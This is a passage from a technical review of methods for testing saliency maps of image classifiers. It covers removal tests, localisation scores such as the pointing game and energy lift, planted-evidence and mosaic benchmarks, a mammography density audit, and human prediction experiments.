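The fill seems to have affected the results too. *AgroVisNet* describes a blurred fill for both tests, but the random order gave areas of 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. With the same fill and images, the two areas should be nearly equal, so the tests probably used different fills. Blurring hardly affects this classifier, whose accuracy stayed above 90% at four of the five blur strengths, so the insertion test may have started from images that still contained most of the evidence. Any map would then have had little room to improve on the random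 order. The hand-sign study has a similar mismatch, with random-order areas of 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. On bark, the areas are 0.342 and 0.354, as expected from a single fill.

Coarse resolution is a weaker explanation. The hand-sign and leaf networks almost certainly have the same design. Both need 132.7 million multiplications per image, and the hand-sign network's 1,690 extra parameters are exactly what 26 more classes add to the output layer, at 65 each. Yet the Grad-CAM maps of hand signs easily beat random on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the bark maps did too with only 7 by 7. Coarse cells can hide a small lesion and pull a map's result towards random, but blurred positions alone shouldn't make it worse than random.

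Chance might explain the insertion result, but probably not the deletion result. *AgroVisNet* used only 50 images for the random order and gives no intervals. If the areas vary between images as much as they did for bark, the deletion gaps are around five standard errors and the insertion gaps less than two. The 50 images might also have been easier or harder than the other 150, which is a good reason to run every map on the same images.

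Testing each leaf with the Grad-CAM map of a different leaf would help settle the matter. The removed regions would keep their usual size and smoothness but would no longer be based on the image being tested. If these swapped maps also scored about 0.35 on deletion, shape would be the likely cause. If they scored clearly worse than the correct maps, the correct maps would contain useful information about the image that the random comparison had hidden.

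*AgroVisNet* also cites the average confidence drop, which is how much the probability falls when a program dims each pixel according to its score, with lower-scored pixels dimmed more. The drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. But a broad map leads to less dimming, and a map that gives every pixel the top score leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result of zero. The preprint gives no confidence drop for the random order, so this measure can't support the preprint's claim that the maps beat the control.

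### Seventeen maps of an AI-image detector

The most careful recent comparison, a July 2026 preprint by Kuturin and colleagues, uses photographs in which the evidence is hard for people to see. They trained detectors to find AI-generated pictures among product photographs from marketplace reviews. Their first detector looked nearly perfect, but it relied mostly on file format, since the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs.

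They then converted only the generated training images to WebP and retrained. The resulting "first-fix" detector gave generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake. They trained the detector they finally selected on images that had all gone through the same last round of compression. Both detectors combine a small trained classifier with features from the same pretrained vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

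The researchers collected 368 photographs of 217 distinct scenes. An AI tool had changed one area in each photograph. For the main comparison, they used 200 of these and 60 fully generated images. They tested fifteen explanation methods and three control maps (random noise, a centred blob and the image's edges). For each map, they blurred patches in order of their scores, computed AOPC, and subtracted the random map's AOPC on the same image. The table gives the average advantage over the random map for some of the maps, with 95% intervals.

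| Map | Edited images | Generated images | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | +0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) | 9.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) | 1.0 |
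| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) | 0.2 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.04 |
| Edges | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.3 |

Attention rollout follows the connections between patches through the transformer's layers, and LayerCAM is another relative of Grad-CAM.

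Of the seventeen maps compared with random, twelve had intervals entirely above zero on the edited images, and eight of those also did on the generated images. The intervals for the centred blob and the edge map were not entirely above zero on either set. The three gradient-CAM variants showed no advantage on either set, and Grad-CAM was worse than random on the generated images.

Chance can't explain twelve successes. If all seventeen maps were useless, on average about 0.4 of them would have an interval above zero on each set. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat edited photographs of the same scene as independent. In another run, Kuturin and colleagues found that grouping by scene widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. The twelve maps' intervals would all stay above zero even if each were 64% wider.

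Random is a weak baseline on the edited images, however. The centred blob had an advantage over random of +0.037, and the two weakest of the twelve successful maps had advantages of +0.045 and +0.051. The centred blob's interval is so wide that the results don't show these two maps are better than always pointing at the middle.

The fill may have helped some methods more than others. The test and the study's occlusion method both blur patches, so they measure nearly the same thing. The method's maps may still be right, but its high rank would be more convincing if the test had used a different fill. Inpainting wasn't an option because a generative model would add the traces that the detector responds to.

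The centred blob's result on generated images resembles its result on leaves. Removing one central region lowered the detector's output less than removing randomly scattered patches, although neither map was based on the detector. The middle of these images may contain less evidence, or removing scattered patches may again damage the image more than removing one compact region. Either would also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage if its maps highlighted compact central areas. Adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer involves extra choices, such as which layer to use, so its failure here is weak evidence about convolutional networks for bark or leaves.

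RISE came first on the edited images, yet only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive scores. The other 195 still ranked the patches usefully, but all their scores were zero or negative, so software that colours only positive scores would have shown them as blank. A good result in a removal test therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can read the map.

### Why the result depended on the detector

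With the first-fix detector, none of the maps did better than random on edited images. The detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and its logit stayed strongly negative whatever the test removed. If the output hardly changes, AOPC is close to zero for every map, and so are the differences between maps. The same happens with classifier B if a test stops before removing 60 motifs.

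The explanation methods were the same for both detectors. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of maps is a property of the detector, and that seems right for these two. But there was hardly any ranking with the first detector, so the study doesn't show that two responsive detectors would rank the same methods differently.

The selected detector is also far from ideal, since it flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs. Its logit must still have responded to many photographs without reaching the threshold, or the maps couldn't have done so well. Comparing the maps' advantages on the 75 flagged photographs with those on the other 125 would test this explanation directly.

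For textures too, filling the whole image may lower the logit only from 6.0 to 5.8. That fill then leaves almost no drop for a map to explain, so a tie with a random map is very weak evidence about the map's quality.

### How consistent the tests are

Several of these results depend on choices that aren't visible in the final score. In one run with the first-fix detector, Kuturin and colleagues replaced the blurred fill with the average colour, and the advantage of the family of methods that remove irregular regions instead of square patches became a disadvantage. They didn't repeat this check on the selected detector, so all twelve successes depend on a single fill.

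The two basic tests can also rank maps differently. On leaves, Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Akter and colleagues ran three removal and restoration tests on brain scans, and these similarly gave conflicting rankings of two versions of a network.

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues used ideas from psychological testing to check whether faithfulness measures rank saliency methods in the same order across images, and whether different measures agree with one another. The rankings often changed from image to image, and the measures often disagreed. The researchers concluded that such rankings can be untrustworthy.

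Averages over many images can be steadier. The seventeen maps in the AI-image study rank in nearly the same order on edited and generated images, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Kuturin and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and colleagues on photographs of objects, in which several methods beat a random baseline after correction for the number of comparisons. But agreement between two sets of images does not rule out a bias that affects both, such as one caused by using blur in both tests.

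A method's good average is also weak evidence that any single map is reliable. On bark, Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.044 lower than random on average. If this difference were normally distributed across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.10, random removal would beat Grad-CAM on about a third of them. Someone judging a single heat map therefore needs to run the test on that photograph.

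### A protocol for textured images

The following procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, apart from whatever the saliency method itself requires.

1. Divide the image into patches a whole number of periods wide, and use the same patches for every map and control. A random order should shuffle these patches and never individual pixels.

2. Choose at least two fills that are likely to fail in different ways, and check that each lowers the logit substantially when it replaces the whole image. Record logits throughout.

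3. Remove the patches from highest to lowest score until nothing is left, then start again with the full image and remove them from lowest to highest. With a single fill, the second run replaces the insertion test.

4. Run the same procedure on at least ten random orders, a centred blob, and the map of another image of the same kind. The borrowed map shows how much of the result comes from the size and clustering of the removed regions.

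5. For each image, subtract each control's area from the map's area, and average these differences over all images. Give a 95% interval for each fill and each direction of removal.

The intervals should come from resampling independent units, such as whole trees or, for medical scans, whole patients. Ali and colleagues took between 10 and 40 photographs of each tree, so 200 photographs could come from only 20 trees. If photographs of the same tree gave identical results, an interval calculated as if all 200 were independent would be too narrow by a factor of about three.

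The test takes a moderate amount of computation. With 20 removal steps, two fills and ten random orders, each image needs about 640 classifier runs, or 128,000 for 200 images. Ali and colleagues measured 15 milliseconds per photograph on a phone. At that speed, the runs take a little over half an hour, not counting the time to make the maps.

If a map marks important places, removing its highest-scoring patches first should lower the logit faster than every control, and removing them last should lower it more slowly. Both results should hold with each fill. If the map outperforms the random orders but not the borrowed map, its advantage probably comes from the shape of its regions or from a general preference for part of the frame.

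If the map scores the same as every control, the spread of scores between random orders on each image can help show whether a better map was possible. With normalised logits and 100 patches, a standard deviation near 0.29 suggests that one patch determines the class, while ten equally important patches would give about 0.09. In either case a better map could have beaten random, so the method has missed something. A spread close to zero means that the order of removal hardly matters for that classifier, image and fill, so a different saliency method wouldn't do any better.

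## Testing a map against a region known in advance

Removal tests have to fill in the removed area, and on a texture the choice of fill can change the result. Another way to check a map is to compare it with an answer settled before the map was made. A researcher can plant the evidence for a class in the image, which shows where the information about the class is. A researcher can also build a classifier whose arithmetic gives the contribution of every patch, which shows what that particular classifier used. Finally, an expert can outline the structure they consider relevant, although the classifier may have used something else.

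### The pointing game

The simplest score for comparing a map with a known region is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The score is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the known region.

The chance level is the probability that a peak placed at random hits the region, which equals the region's share of the frame. If a texture fills 80% of the frame, the chance level is 80%, so even a perfect map can score only 20 points higher. A method with a true hit rate of 85% would need about 250 images for its lead over chance to reach two standard errors.

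For photographs of objects, a random peak is too easy to beat, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. When Zhang and colleagues always pointed at the centre of the image, they hit the right object 69.5% of the time on one standard collection of photographs and 27.7% on another with more crowded scenes. On the first collection, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly less than always pointing at the centre. *READ* (2026) reports that a centre control also gets substantial localisation scores on video.

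Many versions of the pointing game count near misses as hits. Zhang and colleagues extended every region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fair to coarse maps. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this margin raises the chance level for a spot 6 pixels wide from 0.07% to about 2.2%. The effect is much worse for repeated motifs. If the hundred-cell example fills an image of that size, the motifs are about 22 pixels apart, so the 15-pixel margins cover the whole image and every map scores 100%.

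The handling of ties also affects the results. Quantus, a widely used software toolkit, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies inside the region. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the top score in a map made of superpixels. Picking one at random instead removed most of the advantage that LIME and Kernel SHAP had over other methods. Under the Quantus rule, a completely uniform map always scores a hit. The correct map of an even texture would therefore get a perfect score, but so would the map of a method that had failed and returned the same number everywhere.

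### The energy lift

The pointing game uses only the location of the map's peak. A common alternative, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists as the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of the map's total score that falls inside the region. This share also depends on the region's size, since a uniform map has 80% of its score inside a texture that fills 80% of the frame.

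Jaheen corrects for size with the energy lift. If $E$ is the region's share of the total score and $\pi$ is its share of the area, the lift in bits is

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}.$$

Lift is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the average score inside the region to the average score outside. A uniform map has a lift of 0 bits for a region of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. Suppose a lesion covers 1.3% of the area and gets 2.6% of the total score. The average inside is then 2 times the map's overall average, and the average outside is 0.987 times the overall average. The ratio is 2.03, so the lift is about 1 bit.

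When the texture fills 80% of the frame and a map puts 90% of its score there, the ratio is 1.125 to 0.5 and the lift is 1.17 bits. The lift can therefore distinguish maps when the pointing game hardly can. It can't be used when the texture fills the whole frame, because there is no area outside the texture to compare with.

The formula gives minus infinity for a map with no score inside the region, so Jaheen first mixes 1% of a uniform map into every map. The lowest possible lift is then about −6.7 bits. The highest is 12.9 bits for the small lesion and 7.0 for the large texture, so lifts for regions of very different sizes are still not fully comparable.

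### Planted shapes

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), who all later worked on the watermark study, placed T and L shapes in 64-by-64-pixel images. In the easiest task, one class had a T near the top left and the other had an L near the bottom right. In another, the shape could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In a third, every image contained both shapes, and the class depended on whether they differed from the background in the same direction or in opposite directions. The backgrounds were fine noise, smooth blotches or photographs.

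Researchers trained up to three kinds of classifier for each task and tested sixteen saliency methods against four controls: two edge filters, random noise and the image itself. No method was best in every case. On smooth backgrounds, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the saliency methods in the task with moving shapes and the task with two shapes.

This is a poor result for the methods, but the design favoured the filter. A smooth background has almost no fine structure, so the outline of the planted shape supplies most of the sharp changes in brightness. The moving shapes were also very conspicuous, because the researchers had raised the shapes' strength until the classifiers were accurate enough. The mixing weights they report imply that a moving shape differed from a smooth background by roughly five times the background's typical variation.

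In the easiest task the corresponding figure was only about a tenth, yet the classifiers labeled nearly all images correctly. Classifiers can therefore use evidence of very low contrast when it always appears in the same place. However, the study used only one strength for each task and background, so it doesn't show how the maps change as the same shape gets fainter.

Most methods did worse on smooth backgrounds than on fine noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, like the background pixel in the watermark example. They count any score a map gives such a pixel as an error, so a faithful map may do badly on this test.

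If the pixels outside a planted shape cannot predict the class on their own, an accurate classifier must use at least part of the shape, so a map that gives the shape no score is wrong. The classifier may use only one corner of the shape, however, so a map that leaves out the rest is not necessarily wrong. One of the study's measures allows for this by calculating the share of the map's total score that falls on planted pixels, which is 100% for a map that marks only that corner.

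### Mosaics

When a texture fills the frame, placing it beside other textures can give a saliency map a correct region to highlight. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced a suitable test, the grid pointing game, in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. They arranged nine images, each from a different class, in a three-by-three grid. For each class, they made a map and calculated the share of the map's positive scores in the correct cell. The chance level is one ninth, about 11%, because the cells are equal in area. They picked images that the classifier recognised confidently, since a map can't be expected to locate a class that the classifier doesn't recognise.

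The same test would work with nine textures. Böhle and colleagues used photographs from general image collections, and nobody seems to have published a texture version for saliency maps.

However, a score outside the correct cell isn't always a mistake. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The classifier's logit for one breed also responded to the other dog, so a faithful map had to mark both. Two species of birch would probably cause the same problem. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which extends mosaic scores to negative evidence, also warns that true and false importance can only be approximated, because nobody knows how important each pixel really is.

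Rao and colleagues solved this by changing the network. They processed the cells of a two-by-two grid separately and computed each logit from only one cell, so the other three could not affect it. They also put a second image of the target class in the opposite corner. Any score a saliency map gives that corner must be wrong, even though the image there looks like good evidence.

Grad-CAM marked both corners because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a feature for the weave of a piece of cloth has strength 1 everywhere, but the classifier uses only the left half of the cloth. The gradient is $g$ on the left and 0 on the right. Grad-CAM averages these to $g/2$ and multiplies the feature by that average at every position, so both halves score $g/2$. Half of the map's total score therefore lies on cloth that can't affect the output. On a repetitive texture, Grad-CAM can therefore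 show where the pattern occurs without showing which part of it the classifier used. LayerCAM doesn't average the gradient and avoided this error.

The gradient methods were nearly perfect in the same test, but this was guaranteed because the gradient is zero in any cell that can't affect the logit. On ordinary mosaics, where every cell can affect every logit, positive scores from the methods that compute gradients back to the pixels were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. When applied at the network's last layer instead, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead therefore comes from explaining only the last stage of the network, which is easier.

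Blurring the finished maps also helped. With one network, blurred Integrated Gradients maps computed at the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM. Blurring improved gradient-times-input maps with that network but not with a ResNet. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers and scrambles the signs of the contributions.

A mosaic can also change how a classifier behaves. Suppose Classifier B from the hundred-cell example is given a two-by-two mosaic with room for only 25 motifs in the correct cell. Its logit is then 6.25 instead of 10 and responds to every motif, so a plain gradient map marks the cell correctly. On the full image of 100 motifs, the gradient map for the same classifier is blank. Success on a mosaic is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a full-frame texture, unless the class logit is similar in both.

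### Classifiers with exact patch scores

Planting evidence in an image doesn't show which part of that evidence a trained classifier uses. A BagNet narrows this down to a small square of the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes this kind of network, a ResNet-50 modified so that each position in its last layer receives input from only one such square. The network gives every square a score for each class and averages these scores to get the class's logit, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each square contributed.

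The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with squares 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% with squares 17 pixels wide. The network processes about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which it is based on.

A BagNet ignores how the square patches of an image are arranged, like the older texture classifiers that count patches. Researchers can use it to test other saliency methods by comparing each method's map with the BagNet's exact patch scores. This comparison is a real test for occlusion, RISE and gradients computed at the pixels, but it is too easy for Grad-CAM at the last layer. In a network that averages its last layer and then applies linear weights, Grad-CAM's formula reproduces the positive patch scores, apart from a constant factor.

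The answer is exact only for whole squares. A square 33 pixels wide contains about 17 repeats of a weave that repeats every 8 pixels in both directions. The network can combine those repeats in complicated ways before scoring the square, so the map can't show which thread mattered.

Scores can add up to the logit and still depend on one another. Böhle and colleagues built networks whose pixel contributions add up this way, and the resulting maps beat the other methods on their mosaics. But each pixel's weight depends on the rest of the image, so removing one pixel can change the contributions of others. In a BagNet, by contrast, changing one square can affect only its own score and the scores of squares that overlap it.

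A BagNet resembles Classifier A, whose logit is a plain average. It can't reproduce Classifier B, which applies a ceiling after adding up the motifs, so a method that passes the test on a BagNet may still fail on a redundant classifier.

Brendel and Bethge measured how closely the effects of separate image patches add up in ordinary networks. They covered the patches one at a time and then all together, and correlated the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed little interaction between patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed more. VGG-16 also classified 79.4% of photographs correctly after they were scrambled in a way that preserved texture but not overall shape, compared with 90.1% of the originals. Patch scores may be a good approximation for a network like this, but this has to be checked for each classifier.

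### What an outline can show

Real images rarely contain a feature that researchers added for the classifier to use, so researchers often compare the saliency map with an expert's outline instead. But an outline of a tumour doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the tumour's rim, on nearby swelling or on a mark the scanner left in the corner of the image.

In the brain-scan experiment by Akter and colleagues, the normally trained network classified 94.9% of the pituitary tumour scans correctly, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of them, and the tumour got only 3.2% of the map's total score. The network may have used something else, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. The 3.2% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the scan the tumours cover, since that sets the share expected by chance. If they cover 1% on average, the lift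 over chance is about 1.7 bits, and if they cover 3.2%, the lift is zero.

Some researchers add a term during training that rewards a network for producing better-behaved maps, then cite improved overlap with an outline as evidence of success. In their preprint, Akter and colleagues mainly argue that this confuses localisation, faithfulness, and consistency under cropping and flipping with one another. Their own added term rewarded only consistency, which a network could achieve even if its maps always followed a misleading cue.

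In the experiment, the two faithfulness measures changed in opposite directions. Over all scans, the insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, while the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. For meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour, the insertion area instead worsened from 0.96 to 0.90, and the deletion area improved from 0.69 to 0.41.

Deletion and insertion are also imperfect measures of faithfulness, so conflicting results don't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. The results do support the narrower claim that better localisation doesn't remove the need to measure faithfulness. The argument would be stronger if the experiment had measured the consistency that the training rewarded, but the preprint only illustrates it with example maps.

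### An audit of dense breasts

Mammograms partly test how well saliency maps work at low contrast, because lesions are harder to see in dense tissue. In a single-author preprint, Jaheen asked whether the maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study covers 1,345 views with an outlined cancer, from 751 patients, and 632 of the views show dense breasts while 713 show non-dense ones.

Jaheen trained three networks, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T, to tell malignant from benign lesions. The saliency maps for each view came from a network not trained on that patient's images. The three saliency methods were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients with a black reference, and occlusion with a blurred window 12.5 mm wide. A map's peak counted as a hit if it fell within 5 mm of the lesion.

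Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in non-dense breasts. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits can't explain the difference.

However, the two groups had different mixes of cancers. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Solid masses were more common in non-dense breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than masses on the energy lift, so the different mix alone would produce a gap of about half a bit between the groups. Jaheen therefore used a regression that compares lesions of the same type and adjusts for lesion size, breast size, the angle of the view and several other factors. The table gives the score in dense breasts minus the score in non-dense breasts, with 95% intervals.

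| Score and method | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lift (bits), Grad-CAM | −0.86 (−1.23 to −0.51) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| Energy lift, Integrated Gradients | −0.62 (−0.80 to −0.45) | +0.10 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| Energy lift, occlusion | −1.27 (−1.72 to −0.84) | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.12) |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Grad-CAM | −14.1 (−19.3 to −9.2) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −2.0) |
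| Hits per 100 cancers, Integrated Gradients | −10.4 (−14.9 to −5.9) | −3.7 (−8.5 to 1.3) |
| Hits per 100 cancers, occlusion | −12.7 (−17.4 to −8.1) | −6.8 (−11.3 to −1.9) |

In the main test, the gap in energy lift remained significant only for occlusion after correction for testing three methods. The adjusted differences in hits for Grad-CAM and occlusion were not significant after correction for the larger number of secondary tests.

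The occlusion gap also depends on how the adjustment works. The main regression assumed that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally, but a statistical test strongly rejected that assumption. When Jaheen let the effects differ between methods, the gaps became −0.17 bits for Grad-CAM, −0.19 for Integrated Gradients and −0.24 for occlusion, and none was significant. This analysis was exploratory, but it seems more trustworthy than the main regression because its assumption fits the data better. The intervals still include real gaps, as large as −0.71 bits for occlusion.

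Most of occlusion's original gap came from EfficientNet, where it was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50. EfficientNet's occlusion maps had no positive score on the lesion 17.3 percentage points more often in dense breasts, and each of those maps got the lowest possible lift, −6.7 bits. If they would otherwise have had zero lift, this difference alone would create a gap of about 1.2 bits. The minimum is −6.7 bits because Jaheen mixes in 1% of a uniform map, and mixing in 0.1% would lower it to about −10 bits. The size of EfficientNet's gap may therefore depend heavily on the percentage chosen.

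There is also a reason not to adjust for lesion type. Dense tissue may hide masses, so that the cancers radiologists find there are more often calcifications. Density would then affect the maps partly through lesion type, and adjusting for lesion type would remove that part of the effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that precede density, such as breast size and the angle of the view, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits (interval −0.90 to −0.12). Patients with dense breasts receive worse maps on average under either analysis, but it is unclear how much of the difference would remain for the same kind of lesion.

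### Low contrast or less reliance on the lesion

Even a gap for the same kind of lesion could have several causes. The lesion might be fainter, or the classifier might rely on it less. The map would be at fault only if the saliency method failed to mark faint evidence that the classifier does use.

To measure the image's contribution, Jaheen made a conspicuity map by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small bright spots. This control map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there stand out less. Every saliency method had a larger gap than the control map before adjustment, but only occlusion's excess was significant after correction.

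Jaheen then adjusted the regression for the classifier's accuracy and confidence on each view, which raised every adjusted gap by about 0.1 bits. Adjusting for the lesion's visibility as well, based on a radiologist's rating and the conspicuity map, brought occlusion's gap to −0.18 bits, with the other two above zero. This is the expected result if low contrast causes the remaining difference, but it doesn't show whether low contrast affects the classifier or the saliency method.

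Networks with random weights had no density gap, so the gap depends on what the networks learned. This check covered Grad-CAM for all the networks, but Integrated Gradients only for ResNet-50.

The most informative control measured how much the classifiers relied on the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion with the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the calibrated logit fell, and subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This lesion-specific drop was 0.34 smaller in dense breasts before adjustment and 0.24 smaller afterwards. If a classifier uses a lesion less, a faithful map should give the lesion a lower score, so at least part of the poorer localisation in dense breasts may correctly reflect what the classifiers used. In a separate ROAD test of faithfulness, no difference by breast density was significant after adjustment.

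The audit therefore gives no clear evidence that saliency methods neglect faint structures, but it can't rule this out, especially for the faintest ones. A radiologist had found and outlined every cancer in the data, on digitised film, so cancers completely hidden by dense tissue are missing. In an exploratory analysis of masses alone, Grad-CAM's peaks missed 12 more lesions per 100 in dense breasts (interval 3 to 19). This result is worth repeating because dense tissue hides masses more easily than other lesions. Comparing maps of faint and clear masses that the classifier relies on equally would distinguish a fault in the saliency method from a change in the classifier.

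Calcifications may score low more because they are repeated, separate specks than because of their contrast. The outline encloses the whole cluster, including the ordinary tissue between the specks. Suppose a map gives the specks 20 times the background score, and they cover 5% of the outlined area. The average inside the outline is then only 1.95 times the background, a lift of about 1 bit. A solid mass with the same score per pixel would get 4.3 bits, although the map marks both equally well. Outlining each speck separately would remove this penalty, but on the Grad-CAM maps, whose cells are about 6 mm wide, the specks and the tissue between them would still share scores.

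## Testing a map with people

A saliency map can pass a removal test and fall inside the right region, yet a person may still learn nothing from it about the classifier. Testing whether people do learn from it requires an experiment with them. Researchers have given participants quite different tasks, and on some of them a map can score well just because it looks right.

### Four tasks

The quickest task is to ask people to rate a map, for example by how much they trust it or how well it matches their own reasons for naming the class. They can do this without knowing anything about the classifier, so their ratings measure the map's plausibility.

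In a recognition task, people see only the highlighted part of an image and say what the image shows. This measures how well people can identify the class from that part. A map that neatly highlights a tumour could do well on this task even if the classifier had used something else.

In a prediction task, people study examples of a classifier's outputs and then predict its output for new images. This comes closer to testing whether they understand the classifier, but only if the classifier makes enough mistakes on the test images. Suppose a classifier that distinguishes two tree species by their bark is right 95% of the time. A forester who ignores the maps and correctly identifies each tree will predict the output 95% of the time. If the researcher chooses images so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the forester's score falls to 50%, and doing better requires some idea of what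 the classifier responds to. The researcher also has to leave the maps out of the test, because a map could reveal the output without explaining anything.

Researchers can also ask people to estimate how often a classifier is right. Maps that always highlight the object will probably lead people to give a high estimate, which will be correct whenever the classifier is accurate, regardless of what evidence it uses.

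### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest prediction experiment. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's output, then predicted its output for seven new images shown without maps. They could look back at the five examples, so memory mattered little.

One group saw the examples without maps. A control group saw maps of conspicuous areas, computed from the image alone. Six other groups each saw maps from one saliency method. Each person was in only one group, so nobody carried over what they had learned in another.

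The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is a ratio of two success rates:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without maps. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The formula does not use the true class. The overall score is defined as an area under the curve across the three rounds, and the published values match a plain average of the three ratios.

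Colin and colleagues ran this experiment on three pairs of classes. The first was husky against wolf, with a classifier that relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second was leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. The third was kit fox against red fox, from ImageNet. For the husky-wolf and fox pairs, the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown. The researchers gathered data from 1,150 people online. After they removed those who failed attention and comprehension checks, 242, 240 and 241 people remained for the three pairs, or about 30 per group.

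The table gives the overall usefulness of each kind of map. An asterisk marks groups that did significantly better than the group without maps.

| Map shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
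| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM's result on huskies and wolves is the most convincing. Participants who saw its maps predicted 82% of the outputs on average, compared with 62% for those who saw none. This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a misleading cue, because a map that was merely plausible would have marked the animal and led people to the wrong rule. However, the cue here was snow, which is easy to see because it covers a large area and is familiar to everyone.

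None of the methods helped with the foxes.

### How far the leaf task is a texture task

Colin and colleagues picked two leaf families that people can't tell apart by shape, so that participants would have to rely on details such as the veins and the margin. This makes the task partly texture-like, because veins and the small teeth along a leaf's edge are fine, repeated structures.

A leaf's veins and margin are in different places, so a map that marks the margin also shows which kind of structure mattered. But in a full frame of bark, a small patch can contain ridges, fissures and pale spots, and marking the patch doesn't show which of them mattered. The experiment also didn't check whether the classifier's evidence was spread over the leaf, or vary the contrast of the veins. Its results are therefore mainly evidence about fine detail on an object, though they have some bearing on textures.

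Maps that were plausible but unfaithful may also have scored well on this task. The researchers didn't control for participants' prior knowledge of leaves because they expected few of them to know any botany, but participants could learn to tell the two families apart during the experiment. If the classifier was usually right, anyone who learned this could usually predict its output. A map that drew attention to the veins would help them learn it even if the classifier relied on something else. The group without maps was already predicting 79% of the outputs by the third test.

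The benefit also shrank as people saw more examples. The plain-gradient group led the group without maps by 13 percentage points in the first test, 12 in the second and 4 in the third. With about 210 answers per group in each test, a lead of 4 points is about one standard error. All six methods had a smaller lead in the third test than in the first, so the maps may mostly have helped people learn sooner what they would have learned anyway.

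The plain gradient was among the least useful methods on huskies but among the most useful on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that speckled gradient maps suit fine features, while Grad-CAM and occlusion maps are too coarse to show veins. This explanation would matter a lot for textures, but the leaf results hardly support it. Participants averaged 83.4% with Integrated Gradients and 82.6% with Grad-CAM, although only the first result was statistically significant.

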